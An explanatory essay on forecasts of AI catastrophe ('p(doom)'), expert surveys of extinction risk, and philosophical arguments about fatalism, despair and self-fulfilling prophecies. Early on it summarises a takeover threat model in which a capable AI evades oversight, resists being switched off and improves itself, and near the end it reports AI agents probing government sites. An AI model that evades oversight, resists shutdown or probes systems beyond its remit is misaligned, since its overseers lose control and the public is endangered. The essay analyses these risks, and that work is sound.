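# Forecasts of AI catastrophe, despair and fatalism

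## What forecasts of AI catastrophe say, and the attitudes people take to them

Some of the people who build artificial intelligence think it may kill everyone or permanently end human control over the future. Their estimates of the probability range from almost 0% to almost 100%. Whether a high probability of catastrophe is a reason to despair or to stop trying depends partly on what the estimates mean, which is less obvious than it looks, and partly on attitudes that the estimates don't determine.

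The worry is about systems more capable than any today. Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (a research organisation that has warned about this for many years), gives a typical version in IBTimes UK's *Former Google Engineer Believes AI Could Wipe Out Humanity Within 10 Years*. A very capable system pursues some objective, and it treats people as obstacles because they try to limit its resources, change its goal or switch it off. It evades oversight, improves itself and builds infrastructure until it no longer needs its human operators. If its objective then conflicts with human survival, humans lose. This can happen without the system being hostile to anyone.

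### What a p(doom) is

People in the field use "p(doom)" to mean a person's subjective probability that AI will cause human extinction or a comparably permanent disaster. A subjective probability measures confidence. Someone who gives an event 10% should be about as surprised by it as by drawing the one red ball from a bag of ten. We can check such numbers for ordinary events, because about one in ten of the things that a good forecaster rates at 10% should happen. We can't check forecasts of extinction this way, because it happens at most once and nobody would be left to score them.

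A bigger problem is that "doom" has no agreed meaning, and usually no date. Suppose a forecaster named Ruth thinks there is a 40% chance that governments will soon force a serious slowdown in AI development. She puts the chance that humans permanently lose control of AI within ten years at 5% with a slowdown and 30% without one, so her overall estimate is 0.4 × 5% + 0.6 × 30% = 20%. For the period to 2100, her figures are 20% with a slowdown and 50% without one, or 38% overall. She also thinks that half of the ways of losing control end with everyone dead, while in the other half people live on with no say over anything important.

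| Ruth's p(doom) | Within ten years | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|
| Extinction, all policies weighed | 10% | 19% |
| Extinction, if present policy continues | 15% | 25% |
| Loss of control, all policies weighed | 20% | 38% |
| Loss of control, if present policy continues | 30% | 50% |

Ruth can honestly give a p(doom) anywhere from 10% to 50% without changing her views. If a podcast host asks for it, she will give whichever figure comes to mind first.

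Real forecasters' estimates also depend on what counts as catastrophe. In *Human Extinction and the AI Psychosis Factory* (2026), the technology critic Nathan Hamiel calls talk of extinction preposterous, but grants that his p(doom) is above zero if disempowerment counts. Policy assumptions matter just as much. *Will AI kill us all---or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) gives two estimates of the chance of extinction. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of Google DeepMind and OpenAI, puts it at about 50% and names no period. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly puts it at 70% within three years, provided that no regulation or coordinated slowdown comes first. Williams is not necessarily more pessimistic than Irving, because his figure depends on that condition. If he thought a slowdown was as likely as not, and that it would remove nearly all the danger for those three years, his overall estimate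 would be only a little above 35%.

### The spread in late 2026

Forecasts of AI catastrophe made front-page news in September 2026, when Jacob Coxon, who had worked on training models at OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned and accused the two companies of gambling with humanity's future. Evan Hubinger, who leads work at Anthropic on alignment (getting AI systems to pursue what people actually intend), publicly supported him. Hubinger put the chance of human extinction from AI within the next decade above 10%, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026). Paul Christiano, another well-known alignment researcher, saw a "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control in the very near term, according to *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026).

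Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel prize for his part in inventing the methods behind modern AI, told the BBC that a 10% chance of AI catastrophe within a decade did not seem unreasonable to him. He also said in the interview, which IBTimes Australia's *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* quotes, that nobody knows how to estimate the chance. His better-known earlier range is 10 to 20%.

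Soares's estimate is much higher. In October he put the chance of extinction in less than a decade above 50%. He means extinction literally, and told Scripps News' *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers* that he thinks the most likely outcome is that every human dies. Eliezer Yudkowsky, his co-author on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, declines to give a percentage, but claims that if companies build superhuman AI with present methods, everybody dies.

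Sceptics mostly object that the forecasts lack a mechanism. Hamiel complains that the forecasters never explain how AI would kill people, and that they rely on a runaway process of AI improving AI for which he sees no evidence. He dismisses that process a little too quickly, since systems such as the Darwin Gödel Machine already propose and test changes to themselves, including changes that make them better at making further changes, though this falls well short of a self-sustaining acceleration. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of the AI companies, published his own rebuttal in September, which Hamiel recommends. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, objects that nobody can prove or disprove such claims. Eric Xing, a professor of machine learning who also holds a doctorate in microbiology, addressed the most popular scenario, an engineered plague.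 He told Scripps News that assembling a working virus depends on sequence, temperature and order at every step, so an attempt would probably fail.

People who make headlines are a poor sample, so surveys help. The best known is the Expert Survey on Progress in AI, which Katja Grace of the research group AI Impacts has now led four times. Researchers answered the newest round in December 2024, and the results came out in September 2026. *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on the Hungarian business site Portfolio, sets out the results. Grace's team wrote to 19,874 addresses of people who had published at six leading venues, got a response rate of about 10%, and analysed answers from 1,580 respondents. The median estimate of the chance that future AI advances cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" was 10%, and the mean was 18.3%. When three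 versions of the question were pooled, 51% of respondents gave a chance of at least 10%, and 26% gave at least 25%.

The median had doubled from 5% a year earlier, while the mean had risen only slightly from 16.2%. Because people tend to answer in round numbers, a modest shift in concern can move the median from one round number to the next. The sample probably also has too few people from the leading AI companies, which publish less and less at those venues.

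Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* criticized how the 2023 round framed the extinction question. Grace defends the survey in AI Impacts' *FAQ*, saying that people have underrated its methods because of misunderstandings, some of which she blames on her own terse write-up of the 2022 round. The objection that seems hardest to answer, which Hamiel also makes, is that the question combines extinction with disempowerment, so nobody can say how much of the 10% is extinction.

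Other surveys define catastrophe differently, so their figures are easy to misread. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) surveyed 272 experts in three rounds. They judged that 18 of 24 AI risks each had more than a 10% chance of a "catastrophic" outcome by 2030 under business as usual, but that meant roughly a million deaths or 100 billion dollars lost, which is far short of extinction. In spring 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute, which polls experts and practised forecasters and then scores their accuracy, set its threshold at the death of a tenth of the world's population. Insider.gr's *Bloomberg* article on that work gives a fair summary of the state of knowledge, which is that nobody knows whether AI will kill us all, and that it probably won't, but the odds are worryingly high.

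Researchers are less united on what to do. Of those who answered Grace's survey in December 2024, 34% preferred faster global AI progress over the next five years and 34% preferred slower. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports that more than half of the AI researchers in a newer survey favour slowing or stopping frontier development. The difference may be due to the events of 2026, or to a different sample and question.

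One recent set of estimates, from language models, deserves no weight as extra evidence. In *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, Kauk (2026) put Grace's question to 241 models. Their answers were about 10%, the same as the researchers' median, and Kauk thinks they probably reproduce the polls in the training data.

### Is the number too unreliable to despair over?

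A person frightened by these forecasts might reply, with considerable justification, that they are guesswork and therefore no reason for anyone to give up on the future.

Long-range forecasts about AI have been unstable. In 2016, respondents to Grace's survey gave 2061 as the year by which machines would have an even chance of doing every task better and more cheaply than people. In the latest round, respondents gave 2042, but when asked about automating every occupation, they gave 2098. An occupation is presumably a set of tasks, so the 56-year gap is hard to explain, and Grace's team does not claim to understand it fully. If a change of wording can move the date that far, the same people's answers about extinction can't be very reliable.

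Forecasters of AI catastrophe have no base rate to start from. Someone estimating the chance that a bridge will fail can start from how often bridges fail, but no species we know of has built something smarter than itself. Forecasters therefore have to start from analogies and arguments, and they choose different ones.

Selection also affects the forecasts. People who find the case for AI doom silly tend to work on something else instead of writing a careful rebuttal, so the people who stay, and whom journalists call, are mostly the ones it convinced. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a small example. Before a Harvard event on the subject, the audience answered an adapted version of Grace's question, and the median fell in the 40–60% band, compared with 5% among AI researchers in 2023. The organisers' addition of the word "unimpeded" and two years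 of rapid AI progress may explain some of the gap, but much of it must come from who attends such an event. Selection also lowers the estimates of AI researchers, because people who think AI is likely to kill everyone would generally not choose a career making it more powerful.

Because these forecasts are uncertain, a reader may distrust them. Distrusting a forecast should move her back towards what she would have believed without it, which need not be near zero. Suppose she sees a forecast of 60% and thinks there is an even chance that the reasoning behind it is worthless. If she would have said 5% without that reasoning, she should now say 0.5 × 60% + 0.5 × 5% = 32.5%. If she discounts a sceptic's forecast of 0.1% in the same way, she should say about 2.6%, which is higher than the sceptic's figure.

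Hamiel would object to the 5% fallback. He cites a report in which researchers at RAND, a research organisation, could not show in any of their scenarios that AI would definitely threaten extinction, but could not rule it out either. He thinks worriers inflate this sort of tiny remaining possibility. But even with a fallback of zero, the reader ends up at 30%, and to get below 1% she has to be more than 98% sure that the reasoning is worthless. It is hard to justify that much confidence if, as the sceptic says, confidence is out of place on this subject.

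The unreliability of forecasts therefore weakens the case for certainty more than the case for concern. The same even-odds distrust lowers a forecast of 99% to about 52%, which is still dreadful but leaves a substantial chance of avoiding catastrophe. Someone who despairs because the outcome is all but settled no longer has grounds for thinking so, while someone who is very worried still has most of their reasons for worry.

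### Why the experts disagree

Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 people with a background in machine learning, about two-thirds of them academics. Their beliefs fell into two clusters. People in one cluster see AI as a controllable tool. They think that future systems will have no goals of their own, that we can always switch them off, and that talk of catastrophe is overblown. People in the other cluster see AI as an uncontrollable agent and expect sufficiently advanced systems to develop drives for self-preservation and control.

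The tool camp was less familiar with the safety literature. Only 21% of all respondents knew the term "instrumental convergence" at least fairly well. It refers to the idea that agents with very different goals will pursue the same sub-goals, such as staying switched on. Among respondents who knew about scalable oversight (ways of supervising systems more capable than their supervisors), 15% agreed that we can always turn off a misbehaving AI, compared with 41% of the rest.

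Field suggests that much scepticism comes from unfamiliarity with the arguments, but the data support this only weakly. People who knew about instrumental convergence were more likely to reject the view that catastrophic risks are overstated, but the correlation was modest (magnitude 0.23). The causation could also easily run the other way, since people who are worried about AI read about it. Most of the safety researchers in the sample also came through a single safety fellowship. Only one part of the survey could test cause and effect. In it, Field randomly assigned respondents to read one of four short texts, either one of three warnings or an ordinary news story about AI. Opinions barely changed, whichever text people read. With 87 people reaching the final part, the experiment could have missed a small effect, but probably not a large one.

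The two sides also seem to want the same things. In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) used language models to break down the arguments of guests on a popular technology podcast, and human coders checked a sample. On existential risk, the guests disagreed about what causes what and what will happen, but rarely about present facts. Yann LeCun, an eminent AI researcher whose p(doom) is effectively zero, expects capabilities to spread quickly and countermeasures to keep pace, with everyone's personal AI assistant filtering out hostile persuasion like spam. Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist whose figure is 99%, thinks permanent control would require the most complex software ever written to run without a bug for a century or more, with no second chance after a failure. Both regard extinction as unacceptable and accept the same picture of current technology.

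Disagreements of this kind end when the predicted events happen or fail to happen, and the decisive evidence about AI catastrophe may come very late. People who want an agreed estimate before deciding how to feel will therefore probably wait a long time.

### Forecast, pessimism, fatalism, despair

In conversation people treat a high p(doom), gloom, resignation and giving up as one condition. They come apart quite easily.

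A forecast is only a probability, and it can be alarming without being pessimistic. Pessimism is the belief that a bad outcome is likely, and a researcher whose p(doom) is 10% thinks survival is nine times as likely as catastrophe.

A pessimist may still think that action can change the odds. Soares is so pessimistic that he has stopped paying into his retirement account, yet he does not regard catastrophe as inevitable. He wants governments to halt the training of general-purpose AI, and he works to bring that about. Hope means wanting an outcome that one thinks possible but not certain, and letting that possibility count in one's thoughts and plans. Soares has hope in this sense, but he lacks optimism, which is the belief that the good outcome is likely.

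The reverse case is less well known and probably far more common. For example, a product manager at an AI company might put the risk at 1% because he assumes that clever people somewhere are dealing with it, without ever having checked or done anything about it himself. His optimism may be correct, provided enough other people work on the risk instead of making the same assumption.

Fatalism is the belief that the outcome will be the same whatever one does or, in a stronger form, whatever anyone does. A student who thinks that an international treaty would save us, but that her own letters and votes won't affect whether we get one, is a fatalist of the weaker kind. The stronger kind is compatible with any forecast, so someone convinced that technology always works out well, with or without safety research, is also a fatalist.

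A person in despair still wants an outcome but has given it up as lost, and usually no longer has the motivation to pursue it. Fatalism doesn't always lead to despair. A patient waiting for a biopsy result knows that nothing she does now will change it, but she can still hope. People can also despair without being fatalists. A campaigner may be sure that a treaty would work if governments signed it, but have given up on their ever signing. Despair doesn't even require pessimism. A young programmer might sincerely put his p(doom) at 15% and still have stopped planning more than two years ahead, as if catastrophe were certain.

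Behaviour is a poor guide to which of these attitudes somebody has. In a YouGov poll of October 2025, which SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026) discusses, 53% of American adults thought it at least somewhat likely that AI would destroy humanity, yet life went on much as before. Some of them may be fatalists, some may have despaired, and others may have kept to their routines because they had to work.

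## Fatalism: whether a likely or predicted outcome makes effort pointless

Someone who thinks catastrophe is likely may conclude that working against it is pointless. Philosophers have argued about this inference for more than two thousand years, mostly using illness as the example, and their conclusions apply to AI with little change.

### The Idle Argument

The earliest full version that survives comes from Cicero, in *On Fate*. The fatalist addresses somebody who is ill:

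1. Either you are fated to recover from this illness, or you are fated not to.
2. If you are fated to recover, you will recover whether or not you call a doctor.
3. If you are fated not to recover, you will fail to recover whether or not you call a doctor.
4. So there is no point in calling a doctor.

Philosophers called this the Idle Argument, because anyone who accepted it would never do anything. Cicero notes that the argument can be made without fate, by starting from the claim that "you will recover" has always been either true or false. So a fatalist about AI doesn't need to believe in destiny. They can argue that AI either will wipe us out, which makes safety research futile, or won't, which makes the research a waste of money.

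The conclusion is absurd, since the same argument would make it pointless to look before you cross the road, but it is harder to say which step is wrong. Chrysippus, who led the Stoic school in the third century BC, believed in fate and so had to accept premise 1. He objected to the words "whether or not". He said that some things will happen whatever anyone does, while others are fated only together with the acts that bring them about. Laius, for example, can't be fated to father Oedipus whether or not he sleeps with a woman. In the same way, a patient's recovery may be "co-fated" with her calling the doctor, in which case premise 2 is false.

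Cicero's example of something fated to happen regardless of what Socrates does is that Socrates will die on a particular day. O'Keefe (2024), in *Notes to Ancient Theories of Freedom and Determinism*, points out that this is a poor example, because the day a man dies depends a good deal on what he does. A better example is that Socrates will die some day.

Chrysippus's reply doesn't show that calling a doctor helps. A patient may have a disease that no doctor can treat, in which case she will die whether or not she calls one. But she can learn that only from medicine, not from reasoning about fate. A fatalist about AI likewise needs evidence that nothing people do affects the outcome, and the most pessimistic forecasters don't offer any. Yudkowsky and Soares's *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, for example, predicts catastrophe on the condition that someone builds superhuman AI.

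Carneades, a later sceptic, thought that Chrysippus had missed the real difficulty. He argued that if earlier causes produce everything that happens, then nothing is in our power, including the decision to call the doctor. Since something plainly is in our power, he concluded that not everything happens by fate. This is a serious argument about freedom and matters for praise and blame, but it doesn't save the Idle Argument, because calling the doctor can still lead to a cure even if the patient was always going to call.

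### The air-raid shelter

The British philosopher Michael Dummett remembered the fatalist argument as very popular in London during the bombing of the Second World War. *Bringing About the Past* (Dummett, 1964) discusses a version in which a man sets off for the shelter when the siren sounds. A fatalist tells him that either he is going to be killed by a bomb or he isn't. If he is, any precautions will be ineffective, and if he isn't, they will be superfluous. People even applied the argument to individual bombs, saying that each one either had your number on it or did not.

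Dummett accepts the fatalist's opening claim. He thinks denying that statements about the future are already true or false doesn't help much, because the fatalist could begin again with "either this statement is going to become true or it is going to become false". Dummett also accepts that if the man is going to be killed, his precautions will fail, whatever they are. But he rejects the claim that if the man is going to survive, his precautions are superfluous.

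Suppose that Edith goes to the shelter, a bomb flattens her house, and she lives. The fatalist says that since Edith was going to survive, she survives even if she doesn't take shelter. This is correct in a thin sense of "if", in which "if A, then B" is true whenever B is true. But in that sense "if A, then B" is also true whenever A is false, so "if Edith doesn't take shelter, she is killed" is true too, because she does take shelter. Since both sentences can be true together, the first can't show that the shelter did nothing. To show that, the fatalist would have to rule out the second, and he has given no reason to.

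The fatalist might switch to the ordinary sense of "if", which concerns what would have happened had Edith stayed at home. Then his first sentence is false, since she would have died. Dummett prefers not to rely on this sense, because it is notoriously hard to analyse, but the fatalist's argument fails on either reading.

Even the half that Dummett concedes supports fatalism less than it seems to. If Edith's neighbour is going to be killed, the precautions he takes will fail. It doesn't follow that the precautions he didn't take would have failed too. If he died in bed, the shelter might well have saved him. Similarly, if an AI catastrophe happens, whatever people did about it will have been too little, but something else might have been enough.

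### Truth, causes and high probability

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fatalism* (2002) lists arguments for fatalism from logic, from the existence of God and from causal determinism. A reader of AI forecasts is more likely to start from a high probability of catastrophe. None of these starting points is enough by itself to show that an outcome will happen "whatever I do".

Logical fatalism starts from the principle that every statement, including those about the future, is either true or false. If it was already true ten thousand years ago that there would be a sea battle tomorrow, it seems too late for the admirals to deliberate. On the usual reading, Aristotle avoided this conclusion by denying that statements about an open future are true or false yet. Carneades had a less drastic answer, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ancient Theories of Freedom and Determinism*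 explains by separating what makes a statement true from what causes an event. Suppose someone says in 2026 that there will be no AI catastrophe this century, and a treaty signed in 2031 prevents one. The statement was already true in 2026, but it was true because of what happened later, including the treaty, and its truth did not help prevent the catastrophe.

In *Logical fatalism and causal nihilism*, Berkovski argues that logical fatalism implies that nothing causes anything, and he takes this as a reason to reject it. In the wartime example, if the prior truth of "you will survive" made the shelter unnecessary, then the prior truth of "you will be killed" would make the bomb unnecessary too.

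Determinism holds that the past and the laws of nature fix everything that happens later, including what people decide. If so, the outcome is already settled, as the fatalist says, but partly through people's decisions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that a patient's recovery can be causally determined even though he would die without treatment. Similarly, a chess program can be fully deterministic, but someone who wanted it to win would still keep the part that looks for good moves.

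High probability is weaker than either, because it leaves the outcome open. Suppose the risk of catastrophe is 95% without a serious effort to prevent it and 45% with one, and that there is a 10% chance of such an effort. The overall risk is then 0.9 × 95% + 0.1 × 45% = 90%. Someone with this view has a p(doom) of 90% but thinks that a serious effort would cut the risk by more than half. Someone who thinks the risk is 90% with or without the effort has the same p(doom), but only this second person is a fatalist.

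The fatalist's conclusion requires a further premise, that the outcome is equally likely whatever one does. This is an ordinary factual claim, and it is sometimes true. If it can be established, the conclusion follows without any appeal to fate, eternal truths or determinism.

### Forecasts about one's own conduct

The risk of an AI catastrophe depends on what companies, governments and voters do, so any forecast of it includes a guess about their conduct, whether or not the forecaster says so. An astronomer predicting an eclipse doesn't have to guess what her readers will do, because their actions can't affect it.

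Ruth, the imaginary forecaster, put the risk of losing control of AI by 2100 at 20% with a government slowdown and 50% without one. Her overall figure of 38% reflects her uncertainty about whether governments will slow down, so it can't help those governments decide. The risk they face depends on their own decision. If they misread 38% as the risk they face whatever they do, and are so discouraged that they abandon the slowdown, the risk rises to 50%.

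Fatalistic reasoning gets worse as the forecast gets gloomier. A forecaster who is convinced that governments will do nothing will publish a figure close to 50%. A minister may then cite this figure as a reason to do nothing. That argument is circular, because the forecaster based the figure on the expectation that governments wouldn't act.

Dummett says we know about the future partly by predicting it from causes and partly by intending to do things. A man who means to phone his mother tonight doesn't usually work out from his past record how likely he is to do so. If he does, he has stopped treating the call as up to him. Dummett adds that someone who thinks he can predict from causes that an event won't occur can't consistently believe he is able to bring it about. A cabinet that forecasts its own inaction as it would forecast rain therefore can't consistently believe it is able to act,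 and it has no good reason to put itself in that position.

The same inference is not circular when the person making it has almost no influence. Suppose a dental nurse in Leeds reads Ruth's report, and a lifetime of campaigning would raise the chance of a slowdown by one in ten million, which may well be generous. Since the slowdown cuts the risk by 30 percentage points, she would lower the risk by about three in a hundred million. She has almost no influence over what the world's governments do, so she can take Ruth's 38% more or less as given. She is right that she will almost certainly not change the outcome. But this does not amount to fatalism, because her effect on the risk is still greater than zero, and whether so small a difference is worth a lifetime of campaigning depends on what is at stake.

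Groups can't use the nurse's excuse. A political party would be foolish to declare that votes make no difference, even though each of its members could truthfully say so of her own vote. Many of the people who matter most for AI have more influence than a single voter but less than a whole party. A senior engineer at a leading company doesn't control what the industry does, but the forecast she reads is partly about her own colleagues, and they listen to her. The closer a person is to the decisions a forecast is about, the less sense it makes for her to treat the forecast as a reason not to try to influence them.

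### Forecasts that change what they forecast

Publishing Ruth's forecast can also change the risk itself. The sociologist Robert Merton, whose definition *Model-based and empirical analyses of stochastic fluctuations in economy and finance* (2024) quotes, described the self-fulfilling prophecy as an initially false belief that leads people to behave in ways that make it true. The usual example is a bank run, in which a sound bank fails because enough depositors hear that it is unsound and withdraw their money. A self-defeating prophecy prevents what it predicts. If a traffic service announces that a road is clear, for example, drivers switch to it and it soon becomes congested.

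*Price as Focal Point* (2026) describes how a forecast can make its own outcome more likely in prediction markets, where people bet on events and the price serves as a public estimate of probability. When the price moves, people take this as a sign of what informed people think. Donors shift their money and politicians change their strategy, which makes the predicted outcome more likely. The effect is most likely when there is no rival signal, such as polls or an expert consensus. Forecasts can also defeat themselves, when a victory that seems certain keeps the favourite's supporters at home or rouses the other side.

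Published p(doom) estimates differ so widely that another one probably won't change much by itself. A real consensus would have more effect, good or bad. An election forecast can make the favourite's supporters complacent enough to stay at home, but hardly anyone is trying to bring about human extinction, so what matters is whether a grim AI forecast motivates or discourages the people trying to prevent it.

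In 1928 the economist Oskar Morgenstern concluded that this kind of feedback makes accurate economic forecasting impossible, because any forecast with enough authority would change the economy it described. Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, and separately Herbert Simon, answered him in 1954, as Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023) explain in *Performative Prediction*. Let f be the published forecast, as a number between 0 and 1, and let R(f) be the outcome after people react to it. The forecast comes true if R(f) = f. At f = 0 the outcome can't be below the forecast, and at f = 1 it can't be above it. So if the outcome changes without jumps as the forecast changes, the two must be equal for at least one forecast, which the forecaster can publish without making it false.

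Unfortunately there may be more than one, and some may be much nastier than others. The following model is an invented illustration, and its numbers come from no data. Suppose that when the public forecast of catastrophe is f, the actual risk becomes

1 − 2.4f(1 − f).

The subtracted term represents effort. People make no effort when the forecast is 0%, because they feel safe, or when it is 100%, because they have given up. They try hardest when it is 50%, and their effort then lowers the risk to 40%.

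| Public forecast | Resulting risk |
|---|---|
| 0% | 100% |
| 10% | 78% |
| 25% | 55% |
| 42% | 42% |
| 50% | 40% |
| 75% | 55% |
| 90% | 78% |
| 100% | 100% |

A forecast f confirms itself when f = 1 − 2.4f(1 − f), which rearranges to 1 − f = 2.4f(1 − f). Either f = 1, or we can divide both sides by 1 − f and get f = 1/2.4, which is about 0.42. If a forecaster announces 100%, the catastrophe will happen, and if a forecaster announces 42%, its probability will be 42%. Both forecasts are accurate, so we can't use accuracy to choose between them, even though the 100% forecast is accurate only because everybody believed it and gave up.

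In this invented world, only a forecast of exactly 100% keeps people resigned. Suppose that forecasters start at 90%, watch how people respond and revise. The risk is then 78%. Publishing that figure lowers the risk to 59%, and after another revision the forecast settles at 42%.

But this cheerful result depends on the number 2.4. If it is 0.8 instead, the best possible effort lowers the risk by only 20 percentage points, and the 42% solution disappears. The only self-confirming forecast is then 100%, and forecasters who honestly revise their figures will move towards it, discouraging people further with each revision. Other assumptions give other answers. If more alarm always produces more effort, and the risk is 1 − 0.6f, the only self-confirming forecast is 62.5%, and a forecast of 100% would prove wrong because it would lower the risk to 40%. If alarm only discourages people, and the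 risk is 0.4 + 0.6f, the only self-confirming forecast is 100%, and everyone would be safest if forecasters said there was nothing to worry about. If people's response changes abruptly, so that the risk is 80% when the forecast is below 50% and 30% otherwise, no accurate forecast exists.

Researchers who model how forecasts affect outcomes also have to choose between assumptions. *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (2022) considers two. In the first, the true probability moves part of the way towards the forecast. In the second, extreme forecasts pull it back towards 50%. If a risk would have been 80% and a forecaster announces 90%, moving halfway to the forecast raises the risk to 85%, while under the second assumption it falls to about 61%. Which assumption is closer to the truth for AI catastrophe depends on how people react to frightening predictions, which we can learn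 only from experiments and experience.

We also can't rely on forecasters' desire to be accurate to lead them to the better solution. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (2023) shows that a forecaster rewarded for accuracy will generally not settle on a self-confirming forecast strictly between 0% and 100%, because she can often score better by steering events towards an outcome that is easier to predict. In the toy model, which is an extreme case, a forecast of 42% is well calibrated but leaves the outcome uncertain, whereas if she announces 100%, everyone gives up, the catastrophe happens and she gets a perfect score.

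In *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, Perdomo (2025) strengthens the 1954 mathematics and shares the worry. He proves that a forecaster who can randomise and learn from many cases can efficiently find forecasts that match the outcomes they influence, even if small changes in a forecast cause sudden changes in how people respond. He also shows that such forecasts can be as bad as possible, matching the outcomes while explaining none of the variation in them. His method may suit a hospital that predicts heart disease in thousands of patients, but it is less help with extinction, where there is only one case to learn from.

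### Prophecies made in order to fail

If forecasts can change the future, a forecaster might publish one in the hope of being wrong. The German philosopher Hans Jonas thought that the purpose of prophesying doom was to prevent it. In a passage quoted in *Les paradoxes de la prophétie de malheur* (Dupuy, 2020), he says it would be the height of injustice to mock the prophet later because the disaster didn't happen, since the warning may have prevented it.

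This is a good reason not to judge alarms by whether the disaster happened, but it doesn't vindicate every alarm. Disaster also fails to arrive when the alarm was simply wrong. To tell a false alarm from one that prevented a disaster, we have to find out what people did because of the warning and whether that was enough to prevent it. This could be very difficult for AI. If the world is doing well in 2040 after a decade of regulation, Soares and his critics will probably both claim to have been right.

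Jonas's prophet can regard his prediction as a warning, and privately hope. Jean-Pierre Dupuy, a French philosopher who has written about nuclear and ecological disaster, proposes something stranger, which he calls enlightened doomsaying. He says we should treat the catastrophe as destined, imagine looking back from a time after it, and ask what we could have done. He thinks people fail to act because they picture the future as a tree with many branches, only some of which lead to catastrophe, and a disaster on one branch among many doesn't feel real or urgent. Being convinced that it will happen is supposed to make us prevent it. Dupuy isn't recommending resignation, since he insists in *Enlightened Doomsaying and the Concern for the Future* that humans are the sole cause of what will happen to them.

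The biblical story of Jonah shows the problem Dupuy is trying to solve. Jonah was supposed to tell the people of Nineveh that their city would be destroyed. On Dupuy's reading, he ran away because he foresaw that they would repent and God would spare them, which would make him look like a false prophet. Dupuy wants a prophecy of doom to avert the disaster and still remain true.

It is hard to see how it can. Someone who believes that a catastrophe is coming, the way she believes in the next eclipse, can't consistently try to prevent it, as Dummett's remark about prediction implies. And if she succeeds, the catastrophe was never going to happen. *Perfect Prediction Equilibrium* (2014), which develops a formal relative of Dupuy's idea, runs into the same difficulty. It analyses games in which rational players can foresee the outcome, and it eliminates every outcome that the players could not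 all know in advance without contradiction. The paper compares this to the time traveller who kills his own grandfather. A prophecy of doom that saves the city is contradictory in the same way, so it would be eliminated too.

Dupuy's answer, in lines that The Philosophical Salon quotes, is that the fixed future contains both the catastrophe and its absence, in a kind of superposition. He is thinking of nuclear deterrence. Because all-out war is part of the future, the threat of it restrains the rivals, and because its absence is also part of the future, they are not bound to destroy each other. We will know which it was only when the future arrives. But this sounds very much like the ordinary open future, where war is possible and nobody knows whether it will come. If that is what Dupuy means, his view stays consistent only because he has given up the certainty that was meant to motivate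 people.

He could argue instead that treating doom as certain works psychologically, even if it is confused. This might be true of some people. In the toy model, though, certainty of doom is the worst belief people can hold, and a forecaster who wanted to minimise the risk would announce 50%. Exaggerating from 42% to 50% would lower the risk by less than two percentage points, too little to justify the credibility that forecasters would lose once people noticed. Enlightened doomsaying also has to convince the executives and officials who benefit from present policy, because a public convinced of its doom can't do much without them.

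### "If we don't build it, someone else will"

The most influential fatalism about AI concerns its development rather than its consequences. Many people who build AI systems, including some who think the systems may kill everyone, say that nobody can stop the technology because if one company or country holds back, another will build the same thing.

The argument that we should go ahead because someone else will build the system anyway depends on several premises. It must be true that someone else would build it if we didn't, and about as soon, because even a two-year delay could give researchers time to make it safer. Their version must be at least as dangerous as ours. Finally, our restraint must not affect theirs. People tend to assert the first premise without arguing for the others.

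The last premise is often the weakest. Suppose each of three companies would stop if it expected the other two to stop, and would otherwise race. As in the toy model, there are two self-confirming forecasts. The companies will race if they all expect a race, and stop if they all expect the others to stop. The manager who says "they'll build it anyway" may be right about his rivals, but partly because they are saying the same about him. Real companies may not be like this. If one of them would race even against two that had stopped, the three will not all stop, and the other two have a real reason to worry.

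Even if all the premises are true, they show only that one company's restraint would be useless, not that building the system is innocent. A hired killer is still guilty if the client would otherwise have hired someone else. A company might reply that it is more careful than its competitors, so the world is better off with it in the lead. This is a reasonable argument, but it is a claim about comparative safety that outsiders can check, and it abandons the idea that the company's actions make no difference. Every company in the race can also believe this about itself, so the same argument would justify all of them.

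The excuse also affects policy. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped a pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, the company would no longer pause if it had no significant lead over a competitor. The rule makes sense for a company that is certain its rivals won't stop, but if every company adopts it, none will stop in a close race, even those that would like to.

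In *Down with AI doom* (2026), Kate Devlin, professor of artificial intelligence and society at King's College London, criticizes technological determinism, the idea that technology simply arrives and society then adapts. She thinks this idea hides the people who make the decisions and makes their choices look inevitable. In a survey by the institute she leads, 70% of respondents felt that avoiding AI would be difficult or impossible for them. To counter this feeling of powerlessness, she cites lawsuits over copyright, marches against data centres, and tens of thousands of people writing to their MPs about access to private data.

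Devlin is right that nothing about AI happens by itself. But her examples are mostly about how companies use AI and where they put their buildings, and a British consumer who ignores AI summaries will not delay the training of a dangerous system in California or Beijing. Defenders of the better version of the inevitability argument also accept that people make choices, but they say that too many people are choosing and that the least cautious will set the pace of development.

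A leading AI company can pause training, at least for a while, even with competitors close behind. In August 2026 OpenAI paused some of the training of its latest models for two weeks, as Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*. It paused training again in September after its agents had probed US government sites, according to the Associated Press's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites*. But one company made these decisions after alarming incidents, so they are weak evidence about whether the whole industry could stop for years.

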